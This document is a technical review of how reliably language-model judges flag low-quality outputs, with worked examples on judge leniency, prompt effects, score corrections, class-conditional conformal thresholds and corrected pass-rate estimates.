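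GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the 14 judges of programming feedback, none of which rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid items. Here the two models rejected 89.8% and 82.0% of the misaligned answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's true negative rate on one benchmark will hold on a different task.

### The share of errors that are wrong acceptances

Some studies report the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were bad. *SLMJury* (2026) found that this share was roughly 60–65% for its three best small judges. A judge can be much more lenient toward bad outputs than such a share suggests. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of bad outputs and rejects 4% of good ones, and 7.5% of outputs are bad. In 1,000 outputs, it wrongly accepts 56 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly rejects 37 of the 925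 good ones, so about 60% of its errors are wrong acceptances.

The measure is more useful for comparing judges on the same items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* asked ten models to check a chatbot's answers to 600 difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and every combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort scored at least 92.7%. But on the 124 items where between 90% and 100% of these combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones.

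The study treated the majority verdict as correct on all but the 47 most disputed items. If nearly all the judges accepted the same wrong answer, the study would count those acceptances as correct, so it can't measure mistakes that the judges share.

### Whether judges overrate outputs in general

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that four small open models overrated the relevance of texts much more often than they underrated it. But most of the texts were irrelevant, and a judge can't underrate an irrelevant text. For yes-or-no judgments on the 2020 dataset, the published error rates and kappas imply that people considered only about 15% of the texts relevant. The last two columns of the table show each kind of error as a share of the texts on which it was possible.

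| Judge | Overrated, share of all texts | Underrated, share of all texts | Irrelevant texts accepted | Relevant texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.8% | 1.7% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 22% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 4.4% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23.4% | 2.8% | 27% | 19% |

Gemma is clearly lenient, and Qwen is somewhat lenient. Llama overrated three times as many texts as it underrated, yet it was almost twice as likely to reject a relevant text as to accept an irrelevant one. The results for 2019 are similar. On a top-heavy benchmark, the same effect works in the other direction, because most outputs deserve high scores, which leaves more room to underrate them than to overrate them.

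In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, some judges gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This is only limited evidence of overrating, because "rejected" means that GPT-4 preferred another response to the same prompt, and both could be good. The results do show that judges often fail to separate better responses from worse ones. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42.5%. On a 1–10 scale, it gave tied scores in 27.1% of pairs.

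Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the three language models in their main comparison were harsher than people, giving lower average scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of rated items. The Decider, another model that chooses among fixed answers, did so on only four. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, some models tended to overrate and others to underrate, and each model's tendency was the same for sentiment and toxicity.

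A judge can be harsh on average and still overrate bad outputs. Suppose people give 90% of outputs a 5 and 10% a 1, while the judge gives the good ones a 4 and the bad ones a 3. Its scores are 0.7 points too low on average, but two points too high for the bad outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a mild version of this on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Rao and Callison-Burch don't report bias by human label, so their results are evidence against general leniency but don't show that the judges recognized bad outputs.

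### Examples and instructions in the judge's prompt

Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, and the verdicts in those examples can make the judge more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The study kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

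On the first dataset, NExT-QA, the human labels accepted 56.5% of the answers.

| Examples accepted / rejected | Answers the judge accepted | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 / 2, first set | 55.5% | 63% | 54% |
| 2 / 2, second set | 55.0% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 / 1 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% |

When three of the four examples were accepted, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate, and the judge accepted about three quarters of the bad answers. Using three rejected examples did not lower its acceptance rate. On the second dataset, MSVD-QA, the judge's acceptance rate was 19.5 points above the human rate with three accepted examples, and within 2.5 points of the human rate with each of the other three sets.

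Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthen that tendency while rejected ones first have to overcome it. Their results with balanced examples don't clearly support this explanation, since the judge then accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. They also didn't record the probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no", which would have tested it directly.

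The experiment had only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the set skewed towards acceptance also had a different mix of question types. Its result could partly come from those particular examples. The experiment also used one small judge and didn't test a set in which all four examples were rejected.

Even so, the finding may help explain the low true negative rates in the study of programming feedback. Jain and colleagues' prompt included a worked example, and the only feedback they print from it is labelled "valid". Repeating the experiment with an invalid item in the example would show how much of the leniency came from the prompt.

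Raad and colleagues gave the judges two aligned and two misaligned examples. This raised the share of misaligned answers that Fanar rejected from 25.7% to 45.2%, but the other three judges became slightly more lenient.

Longer instructions can also make a judge stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed rules and examples. Accuracy hardly changed, so the long prompt mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Asking the models to reason less had little effect on accuracy or on the share of errors that were wrong acceptances.

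### Why a fitted correction raises low scores

A developer who finds that a judge's scores are inaccurate may fit a correction to human labels, usually by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. When most of the labels are high, this tends to raise the scores of bad outputs, even if the judge had recognized them as bad.

Suppose people rate 950 outputs 5 and 50 outputs 1, and a judge gives only the scores 2 and 5. It gives a 2 to 40 of the 50 bad outputs and to 95 of the 950 good ones. The least-squares correction replaces each judge score with the average human label of the outputs that received it.

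| Judge score | Bad outputs (label 1) | Good outputs (label 5) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 95 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 10 | 855 | 4.95 |

Good outputs far outnumber bad ones, so most outputs with a score of 2 are good outputs that were misjudged, and the correction raises that score to 3.81. The mean squared error over all outputs falls from 1.06 to 0.61, and the average bias disappears. But the average overestimate for bad outputs grows from 1.6 to 3.0 points.

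The size of the correction depends on the share of bad outputs as well as on the judge. If half of the 1,000 outputs were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the correction would lower a score of 2 to 1.44.

The same thing happens with a linear correction for a judge that uses the whole scale. The correction moves scores towards the average human label, and moves them further when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human labels. Based on the published correlation and the bias at each level for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a linear correction would raise the average score of the worst answers from 1.9 to about 2.9.

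The corrected score is still a good estimate of the average human label among outputs with a given judge score, but a developer who keeps using an old cut-off can miss bad outputs. In the example, a rule that sends every output with a score below 3 to a human reviewer catches 40 of the 50 bad outputs before the correction and none after it. The corrected scores keep the same order, so moving the cut-off to 4 would catch the same 40.

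## Experiments on class-conditional calibration with rare classes

Setting a separate threshold for each human label should restore coverage for bad outputs, but may make the prediction sets too large to be useful. Kumar and colleagues did not do this, but they publish how often each judge gave each score to answers at each quality level, which is enough to calculate the effect of separate thresholds.

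### Separate thresholds for LLaVA-Critic and Gemini

The table shows the scores that LLaVA-Critic gave to the answers at each level of MLLM-as-a-Judge. The calculation omits finite-sample corrections, which are small with hundreds of answers per level.

| Human label | Judge gave 1 | Judge gave 2 | Judge gave 3 | Judge gave 4 | Judge gave 5 | Coverage with one threshold of 2 | Own 90% threshold |
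|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 23.4% | 14.0% | 62.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 32.2% | 17.1% | 82.8% | 3 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 42.0% | 27.2% | 100% | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 96.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 38.4% | 46.7% | 95.8% | 2 |

A threshold of 1 covers 75% of all answers and a threshold of 2 covers 92%, so the single threshold for a 90% target is 2. That threshold covers only 62.5% of the answers that people rated 1. (The unrounded R2CCP intervals covered 53.0%.) For 90% coverage at level 1 alone, the threshold has to be 4, because a threshold of 3 covers 85.9%.

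Separate thresholds raise coverage to at least 93% at every level and to 100% at level 1. But labels 1, 2 and 3 stay in every set, because no judge score is far enough away to rule them out. Label 4 is included only if the score is within one point of it, and label 5 only if the score is within two. The set is therefore {1, 2, 3} for scores of 1 and 2, and the whole scale for scores of 3, 4 and 5. About 86% of answers get the whole scale, and the average set grows from 3.7 labels to 4.7.

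Measuring the residual differently would not help. LLaVA-Critic gave each of the five scores to at least 12.9% of the worst answers, so leaving out label 1 after any one score would miss more than the permitted 10% of them. A rule could drop label 1 at random after some of the 5s, but it could then give different sets to answers with the same score. The judge's probabilities contain more detail than its whole-number score, but they don't seem to help much either, since most of R2CCP's rounded intervals for answers rated 5 still spanned the whole scale.

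Gemini 2.5 Flash is much better at recognizing bad answers. Of the answers rated 1, it scored 61.7% as 1, 15.5% as 2, 6.4% as 3, 5.2% as 4 and 11.3% as 5. A threshold of 3 covers scores of 1 to 4, or 88.8% of these answers, so a 90% target still requires a threshold of 4, which keeps label 1 in every set. An 85% target lowers the threshold to 3, which excludes label 1 when the score is 5. This removes label 1 from the sets of 64% of the answers rated 5 and 52% of those rated 4. Even then, only 17% of the answers whose sets contain label 1 are rated 1, compared with 11.2% of all answers.

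Separate thresholds restore coverage, but they can't make the judge better at telling bad answers from good ones. They do make this weakness visible, because a developer who sees predictions that span the whole scale for most answers knows that the judge hasn't ruled out any score.

Gemini's result at 90% also depends on very few labels. Gemini gave a 5 to about 72 of the 641 worst answers. If about ten of those were good answers that the single annotator had marked down by mistake, correcting them would lower the threshold from 4 to 3.

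### Sharing thresholds between similar classes

MLLM-as-a-Judge has hundreds of answers at the bottom level. Many image collections have only a few examples of each rare class, and researchers have developed several ways to calibrate with so little data.

Ding and colleagues group classes with similar residuals and set one threshold for each group. They use part of the calibration data to compute several percentiles of each class's residuals, such as the 50th and the 90th, then group classes with similar percentiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They use the rest of the calibration data to set the thresholds.

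The guarantee holds on average within each cluster. For a single class, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative residual distributions of any two classes in the cluster. For example, if a residual has an 85% chance of being at most 2 in one class and an 80% chance in another, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, ε is 5 percentage points.

The table shows their results for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

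| Calibration images per class | One threshold: gap / set size | One per class: gap / set size | One per cluster: gap / set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |

With 10 images per class, separate thresholds produce sets of 354 labels, while clustering produces sets of fewer than three. With 75 images per class, separate thresholds are as accurate as clustering and their sets are only slightly larger. On iNaturalist, where some species families are much rarer than others, separate thresholds still produce sets of 55 labels with an average of 75 images per class, while clustering produces sets of 3.8. Ding and colleagues recommend separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100 examples.

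The gap is the same size whether coverage is too high or too low. With a 90% target, a class whose label is in every set has 100% coverage and a gap of 10 points, the same gap as a class with 80% coverage. The difference matters to a developer worried about missed bad outputs, because at 80% coverage the sets for one in five bad outputs leave out the correct label.

Clustering also protects the rarest classes least. If a class has fewer than nine items in the clustering data, the method cannot place it in a cluster, so the class gets the threshold computed from all classes together. In a judge benchmark with few bad outputs, that threshold would come mostly from good outputs, which is the problem separate thresholds are meant to solve.

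### Ranks, penalties and retraining

*Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (Shi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate threshold for each class but adds a filter. A label stays in the prediction set only if its residual is within the threshold and the model ranks it among its top k guesses, where k can differ by class. The filter uses up part of the permitted error. If a judge ranks label 1 among its three most likely ratings for 96% of the outputs that people rate 1, the filter misses the other 4%. With a 90% coverage target, the threshold may then miss only another 6%.

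In theory, the method keeps the full guarantee for every class. The proof assumes that the filter's error rate for each class is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from labelled examples, and rare classes have few. To allow for this, Shi and colleagues raise the coverage target by an amount that shrinks as a class gets more data, and tune it on the calibration set.

In one test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the method's sets averaged 22 labels, compared with 51 for ordinary class-conditional calibration and 38 for clustering. On CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, its sets were exactly the same size as those from ordinary class-conditional calibration, so a gain on a five-point scale is unlikely. A judge that gives 14% of the worst answers a 5 may also rank label 1 near the bottom for many of them, and the filter would then have to keep almost every label.

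In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) give up the coverage guarantee for each class. They call the most common classes, which together make up half the data, the "head" and the others the "tail". Their method uses a single threshold but adds a penalty to the residual of any head label that the model ranks low. This removes some head labels from the prediction sets and raises the threshold, which lets in more tail labels. The method guarantees only marginal coverage, but they prove that a suitable penalty makes the difference in coverage between head and tail no larger than it was without the penalty.

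The penalty was tested on a version of ImageNet in which the calibration and test data were also unbalanced. With one minus the label's probability as the residual, the penalty reduced the difference between head and tail coverage from 7.5 percentage points to 1.2, but increased the average set from 15.4 labels to 17.9. Using separate ordinary thresholds for the head and the tail reduced the difference to 2.0 points with sets of 17.2 labels, and guarantees coverage for each group. The penalty therefore improves little on a much simpler method. Using one threshold per class was useless here because the sets contained about 943 of the 1,000 labels.

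Liu and colleagues also report a version with a penalty proportional to each class's frequency. With another type of residual, it reduced the average gap per class from 19.0 points to 15.9. These figures are hard to interpret because the test data had only 2,453 images for 1,000 classes. If a class has two test images and its true coverage is exactly 90%, measured coverage is 100%, 50% or 0%. The expected gap is then 16.2 points, so most of the reported gap could be noise.

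*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the threshold. Training penalizes large prediction sets, with a separate penalty weight for each class. A class's weight goes up if its sets are too large on validation data and down if they are small enough. After training, the method uses an ordinary single threshold, so it guarantees only marginal coverage.

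On CIFAR-100 with unbalanced training data, the method produced sets averaging 3.0 labels, compared with 8.3 after standard training and 4.2 for the best earlier method. Its average gap per class was 4.5 points, compared with 6.9 and 4.9. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic, it reduced the average set size from 5.3 labels to 3.6.

Marani et al. and Shi et al. both made classes rare in the training data but left the calibration and test data unchanged. Their experiments show how to calibrate a model that has seen few examples of a class, but not how to set a threshold from a few examples, which is the difficulty with rare bad outputs.

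### From hundreds of classes to five levels

With 1,000 classes, data run short because there are so many thresholds to set. A five-point scale needs only five, and usually just one or two levels lack data, so the other levels gain nothing from sharing data.

The default settings for clustering also work badly with so few classes. Ding and colleagues use a share K/(75 + K) of the calibration data for clustering, where K is the number of classes with enough examples. This share is 93% for 1,000 classes but 6.25% for five levels. The bottom level would need 144 items for an average of nine to be used for clustering. With many fewer items, the bottom level would usually get the threshold for all levels together, and with 144, a developer could already set a separate threshold for it without clustering.

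A head–tail split also fits the scale poorly. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, levels 4 and 5 make up 54% of the answers, so they would be the head and levels 1, 2 and 3 the tail. Almost half of the tail answers are 3s, and only about a quarter are 1s. As with marginal coverage, the misses can all fall on level 1, so 90% coverage of the tail allows coverage of level 1 as low as 59%.

Class-adaptive training would require retraining the judge, which a developer can't do with a model available only through an API. It might work for a small network like the one in R2CCP, but training would use up some of the few bad outputs.

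### Merging levels and borrowing from a neighbour

Quality levels are ordered, unlike image classes such as flamingos and water jugs. It seems reasonable to expect a judge to behave similarly on outputs rated 1 and 2, so a developer with too few 1s could calibrate the two levels together.

For LLaVA-Critic, a pooled threshold of 3 covers 93% of the answers at levels 1 and 2 combined. This meets the 90% target, but coverage is 100% at level 2 and only 85.9% at level 1. The two levels' cumulative residual distributions differ by up to 21 points, so the bound from Ding and colleagues guarantees only 69% coverage. The bound based on level 1's share of the merged group is tighter here, at 79%.

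The developer could instead merge 1 and 2 into a single label, "bad", and check only whether the set contains it. LLaVA-Critic gave 15.6% of these answers a 5, so "bad" would have to stay in every set even with an 85% target. It gave 14.0% of level 1 answers a 5, so with separate labels the same target would allow the set to omit label 1 when the judge gives a 5. Merging helps when there are too few items to set a threshold, but not when the judge gives top scores to bad answers.

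Using level 2's threshold for level 1 is riskier. With an 80% target, level 2's threshold for LLaVA-Critic is 2, which would cover only 62.5% of the answers at level 1. Residuals can be larger at the bottom of the scale because the judge's score can be off by up to four points for an answer rated 1, compared with three for an answer rated 2.

Borrowing a cut-off on the judge's score from outputs rated 2 is safer than borrowing a threshold on the residual. Suppose outputs rated 1 are at least as likely as outputs rated 2 to score at or below any given cut-off. Then if at least 90% of the 2s score at or below a cut-off, at least 90% of the 1s do too. The developer can keep label 1 in the prediction set for every score up to that cut-off, even without any outputs rated 1.

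The assumption holds at every cut-off for LLaVA-Critic and Gemini, but not for Phi-4. Phi-4 gave scores of 4 or less to 90.6% of the answers rated 2, so the borrowed rule would exclude label 1 whenever Phi-4 gives a 5. But Phi-4 also gave a 5 to 13.0% of the answers rated 1, so coverage for label 1 would be 87%. A shortfall of three points may be acceptable when the alternative is no usable threshold. Phi-4 might do worse on another task, though, and a developer with no answers rated 1 couldn't check.

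Separate thresholds can also produce a set that skips a label. Phi-4's 90% thresholds are 4 for label 1 and 2 for each of the other labels, so a judge score of 5 gives the set {1, 3, 4, 5}, which includes the worst label but not the second worst. Adding label 2 can't reduce coverage, but the set then includes every label on the scale.

Some conformal methods, such as OrdinalAPS, avoid such holes by building only unbroken sets. Kumar and colleagues tested OrdinalAPS on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Its intervals averaged 3.99 points out of a possible 4, so it almost always returned the whole scale, and they covered 99.9% of the labels. With GPT-4o mini on fluency, its intervals were narrower but usually missed the human label. Respecting the order of the labels made the sets easier to read, but it didn't make up for uninformative or badly placed scores.

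### Limiting one kind of error

A developer who only needs to accept or reject outputs can use a one-sided rule like Vovk's for spam. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on language models that screen email for phishing and spam. They calibrated only on legitimate messages, aiming to flag no more than 1% of them.

Each model gives an email a suspicion score. The method compares this score with the scores of 2,000 legitimate calibration emails to compute a p-value, and flags the email if the p-value is 0.01 or less. It does not guarantee any level of recall, the share of unwanted emails it catches.

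The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. The table compares this method with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data. The study trained BERT, a small language model, for the task, but only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are older general-purpose models.

| Model | Distinct scores | Legitimate flagged / recall, ordinary threshold | Legitimate flagged / recall, conformal threshold |
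|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, one run with random sampling | 33 | 3.6% / 87.2% | 0.5% / 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of three such runs | 105 | 1.9% / 88.2% | 0.5% / 73.2% |

The conformal threshold met the 1% target every time, but GPT-4o's recall fell sharply. With only ten distinct scores, many emails are tied, and the method must flag all the emails with a given score or none. No cut-off on GPT-4o's scores flagged close to 1% of legitimate emails, so the method used one that flagged 0.1%. Averaging three runs broke many of the ties and raised recall to 73.2%, at three times the cost.

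Rescaling the scores with isotonic regression or temperature scaling gave exactly the same results as the ordinary threshold for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither method can separate emails that have the same score.

This comparison may understate how well an ordinary threshold can perform. A cut-off that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would almost never flag 4.0% of similar test emails by chance. More likely, the threshold was set at a percentile and every email tied at that score was flagged. A developer who counted the ties would probably have chosen the same cut-off as the conformal method.

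Small differences in false alarms matter when unwanted emails are rare. If 2% of emails are unwanted, the conformal threshold for BERT flags 58 legitimate emails per 10,000, compared with 83 for the ordinary threshold. This raises the share of flagged emails that are unwanted from 71% to 78%.

The emails came from several public collections, and a simple classifier identified an email's collection 97.7% of the time. Phishing emails may therefore be easier to separate from legitimate ones than fluent bad answers are from good ones.

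Applied to a judge, this method would limit the share of good outputs that the judge rejects. It needs only good outputs for calibration, and a top-heavy benchmark has many. Suppose a developer counts answers rated 4 or 5 as good and will accept flagging at most 10% of them. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, Gemini gave 9.3% of the good answers a score of 1, so the developer can flag every answer with that score, which catches 61.7% of the answers people rated 1. With a 5% limit, even a score of 1 is too common among good answers, so the developer can't flag any. LLaVA-Critic would catch 45.5% of the answers people rated 1 with the 10% limit and 32.6% with the 5% limit. Gemini separates good and bad answers better overall, but it gives only whole-number scores, and none of them works as a cut-off for the 5% limit.

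A developer who instead wants to limit missed bad outputs has to calibrate on bad outputs, and a finite threshold for a 1% error rate needs at least 99 of them. Bista and colleagues had 2,000 examples of the class they wanted to protect, but many benchmarks may not have 99 outputs at the bottom level.

Fermanian and colleagues describe an alternative to averaging for judges that score each output several times. The developer builds a class-conditional set from each run and keeps the labels that appear in at least half of the sets. Guaranteeing 90% coverage requires a 95% target for each set, which raises the minimum number of items per label from 9 to 19. They also derive a less cautious voting rule, but it assumes that repeated scores for a new output behave like scores from separate items of the same class, when they are likely to be more alike.

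### Conditioning on the human label or on the judge's score

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each judge score. Ding and colleagues note that the groups in Mondrian calibration can depend on the input, the label or both. The judge's score can define the groups because it is available for every new output. This also avoids the shortage of data at the bottom level, because each group contains every calibration item with that score, whatever its human label.

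The table shows how people rated the answers that received each score from LLaVA-Critic. The percentages follow from the judge's scores at each level and the number of answers at that level. Each score-based set contains the most common human labels for that score, added one at a time until they cover at least 90% of the answers with that score.

| Judge score | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Set based on judge score | Set based on human label |
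|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 25% | 14% | 12% | 5% | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 8% | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | 12% | 18% | 27% | 27% | 16% | whole scale | whole scale |
| 4 | 7% | 11% | 25% | 33% | 24% | {2, 3, 4, 5} | whole scale |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 38% | 32% | {2, 3, 4, 5} | whole scale |

Calibrating by judge score targets coverage among answers with the same score. When the judge gives a 4, the set contains the human label 93% of the time. But the sets leave out label 1 whenever the judge gives a 4 or 5, so they cover only 62.5% of the answers that people rated 1, the same as a single threshold. Few answers with a score of 4 are that bad, so missing all of them lowers coverage in that group by only seven points.

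With calibration by human label, every answer that people would rate 1 now has label 1 in its set. But coverage can be low for a particular judge score. When the judge gives a 2, the set {1, 2, 3} contains the human label only 73% of the time, because people rated the other 27% of those answers 4 or 5.

Deciding whether to trust an individual score requires the guarantee by judge score, while catching bad outputs requires the guarantee by human label. Only the guarantee by human label still holds when the share of bad outputs changes. If the share of answers rated 1 rose from 11.2% to 30% and the judge behaved as before, coverage after a score of 4 would fall from 93% to 79%.

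A developer can get both guarantees by taking the union of the two sets for each score, since adding labels never lowers coverage. For LLaVA-Critic, the union is {1, 2, 3, 4} when the model gives a score of 1 or 2, and the whole scale when it gives any other score.

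## Finding and weighting enough low-quality examples

When bad outputs are rare, a sample that estimates their overall share well may contain too few of them to set a threshold for the bottom level or measure a judge's true negative rate. The choice of which outputs to label therefore matters a lot.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge's pass rate, the share of outputs it accepts, usually differs from the share that people would accept. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of good outputs and p the pass rate. The equation behind Jain and colleagues' regression, p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR), then gives

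θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The share of bad outputs is 1 − θ, which equals (TPR − p) / (TPR + TNR − 1). The formula works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning TPR + TNR is greater than 1.

The pass rate comes from n outputs that only the judge has rated. The other two rates come from human-labelled outputs, m₁ of them good and m₀ bad. The corrected share has a variance of approximately

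[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Judge ratings cost little, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels. When the judge is weak, the denominator is small, which magnifies every error.

### Two hundred labels when bad outputs are rare

The judge from the earlier example accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones. If 92.5% of outputs are good, its pass rate is 94.4%, which is less than two points too high because the good outputs it rejects nearly offset the bad ones it accepts.

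A random sample of 200 outputs contains about 15 bad ones. With a very large number of judge ratings, the corrected estimate of the share of bad outputs is right on average, at 7.5%, but its 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 22%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the good outputs. The numerator, TPR − p, is only 1.6 points, and the true positive rate (TPR) has a standard error of 1.4 points even with 185 good outputs. If that rate were 97.5% instead of 96%, the estimated share of bad outputs would be 13.7%, and if it were 94.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%.

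A developer who can choose how many good and bad outputs to include can do slightly better. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten outputs of each kind, and use it to estimate κ = (1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR). They then divide the remaining labels so that m₀/m₁ is about (1/p − 1)√κ. The table compares this allocation with a random sample and an even split.

| Bad / good outputs with human labels | Margin of error, overall share of bad outputs | Margin of error, true negative rate |
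|---|---|---|
| 15 / 185 (random sample) | ±14.7 points | ±21.9 points |
| 41 / 159 (pilot rule) | ±14.2 points | ±13.3 points |
| 100 / 100 | ±17.2 points | ±8.5 points |

The even split is the worst of the three for the overall share and by far the best for the true negative rate. The pilot rule assumes both rates are close to 100%. They are not here, but the rule still comes close to the smallest possible margin for the overall share, ±14.1 points.

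Ignoring the judge and reporting the share of bad outputs in the random sample would give a margin of error of only ±3.7 points, much smaller than any of these. The correction is less precise because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's two rates, and does not use what a random sample shows about how common bad outputs are.

The table also omits the labelling needed to find bad outputs, since nobody knows which outputs are bad until people have labelled them. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, finding ten for the pilot means labelling about 133 randomly chosen outputs, and finding 100 means labelling about 1,330. The even split therefore makes sense mainly for developers who already have a collection of known failures.

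Such a collection is useful for tracking changes. Suppose the pass rate falls by 1.6 points after an update, while the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. The share of bad outputs has then risen by 1.6 points divided by TPR + TNR − 1, or 7.5 points. Errors in the numerator cancel, so the uncertainty comes only from the denominator. With 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the denominator's 95% interval implies a rise of between 5 and 13 points. With 15 bad and 185 good outputs, the denominator's interval includes zero, so the interval for the rise has no upper limit.

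### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, using 1,000 judge ratings and 200 human labels. They tried 21 values for the true share of good outputs and repeated each test 10,000 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time at every value. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

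They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the comparisons used for calibration, the correction removed nearly all the bias from the win rates of six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Removing bias does not always improve decisions. Across 100 random splits, Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never ranked the six models correctly, while the corrected win rates ranked them correctly in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts gave the right order in 86 splits, and the correction lowered this to 46 because it added noise. When 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, the correction raised the number of correctly ranked splits from 61 to 75.

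None of seven judges made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. This is much harder when bad outputs are rare. If a judge's two rates are equal, the paper's condition implies that both must be at least 94.2% when 7.5% of outputs are bad, and at least 99.0% when 1% are.

The correction also extends to rating scales, where it needs the probability of each judge score for each human label. In a simulation with six levels, 50 of 1,000 items belonged to the lowest level. The average estimate was 39.8 items from the raw scores and 53.7 after correction. But the published standard errors, from ten repetitions, imply that individual corrected estimates varied about twice as much as raw ones, so the typical error was about 12 items with or without the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest merging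 rare levels or assuming that the judge is rarely off by more than a level or so.

### Estimating everything together

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate the share of bad outputs and the judge's two rates. They choose the values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most likely, so the method does use the number of bad outputs in the random sample. They also restrict each of the judge's rates to a 75% credible interval based on the human-labelled sample, which introduces a little bias but reduces the variance.

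By their formulas, a weak judge can add little. Without the restriction, a very large number of verdicts reduces the variance of an estimate from human labels alone by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. For the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, ρ² is about 0.06, so its verdicts add as much precision as about 12 extra human labels on top of 200. If it rejected 90% of bad outputs instead of 25%, its verdicts would add as much as about 240 extra labels.

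On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Sorting outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reductions to about 23% and 30%. The reductions were largest when human labels were scarce.

The main simulations had failure rates of 40% to 60%, and an appendix reports weaker results for rare failures. With 1% bad outputs, 100 human labels and a judge that was right 99% of the time on both kinds of output, the method's mean squared error was 0.0060, or a typical error of almost 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for simple counting. The average estimate was only 1.8%, so a few very inaccurate estimates probably caused most of the error. With 2% bad outputs, the method did slightly better than counting.

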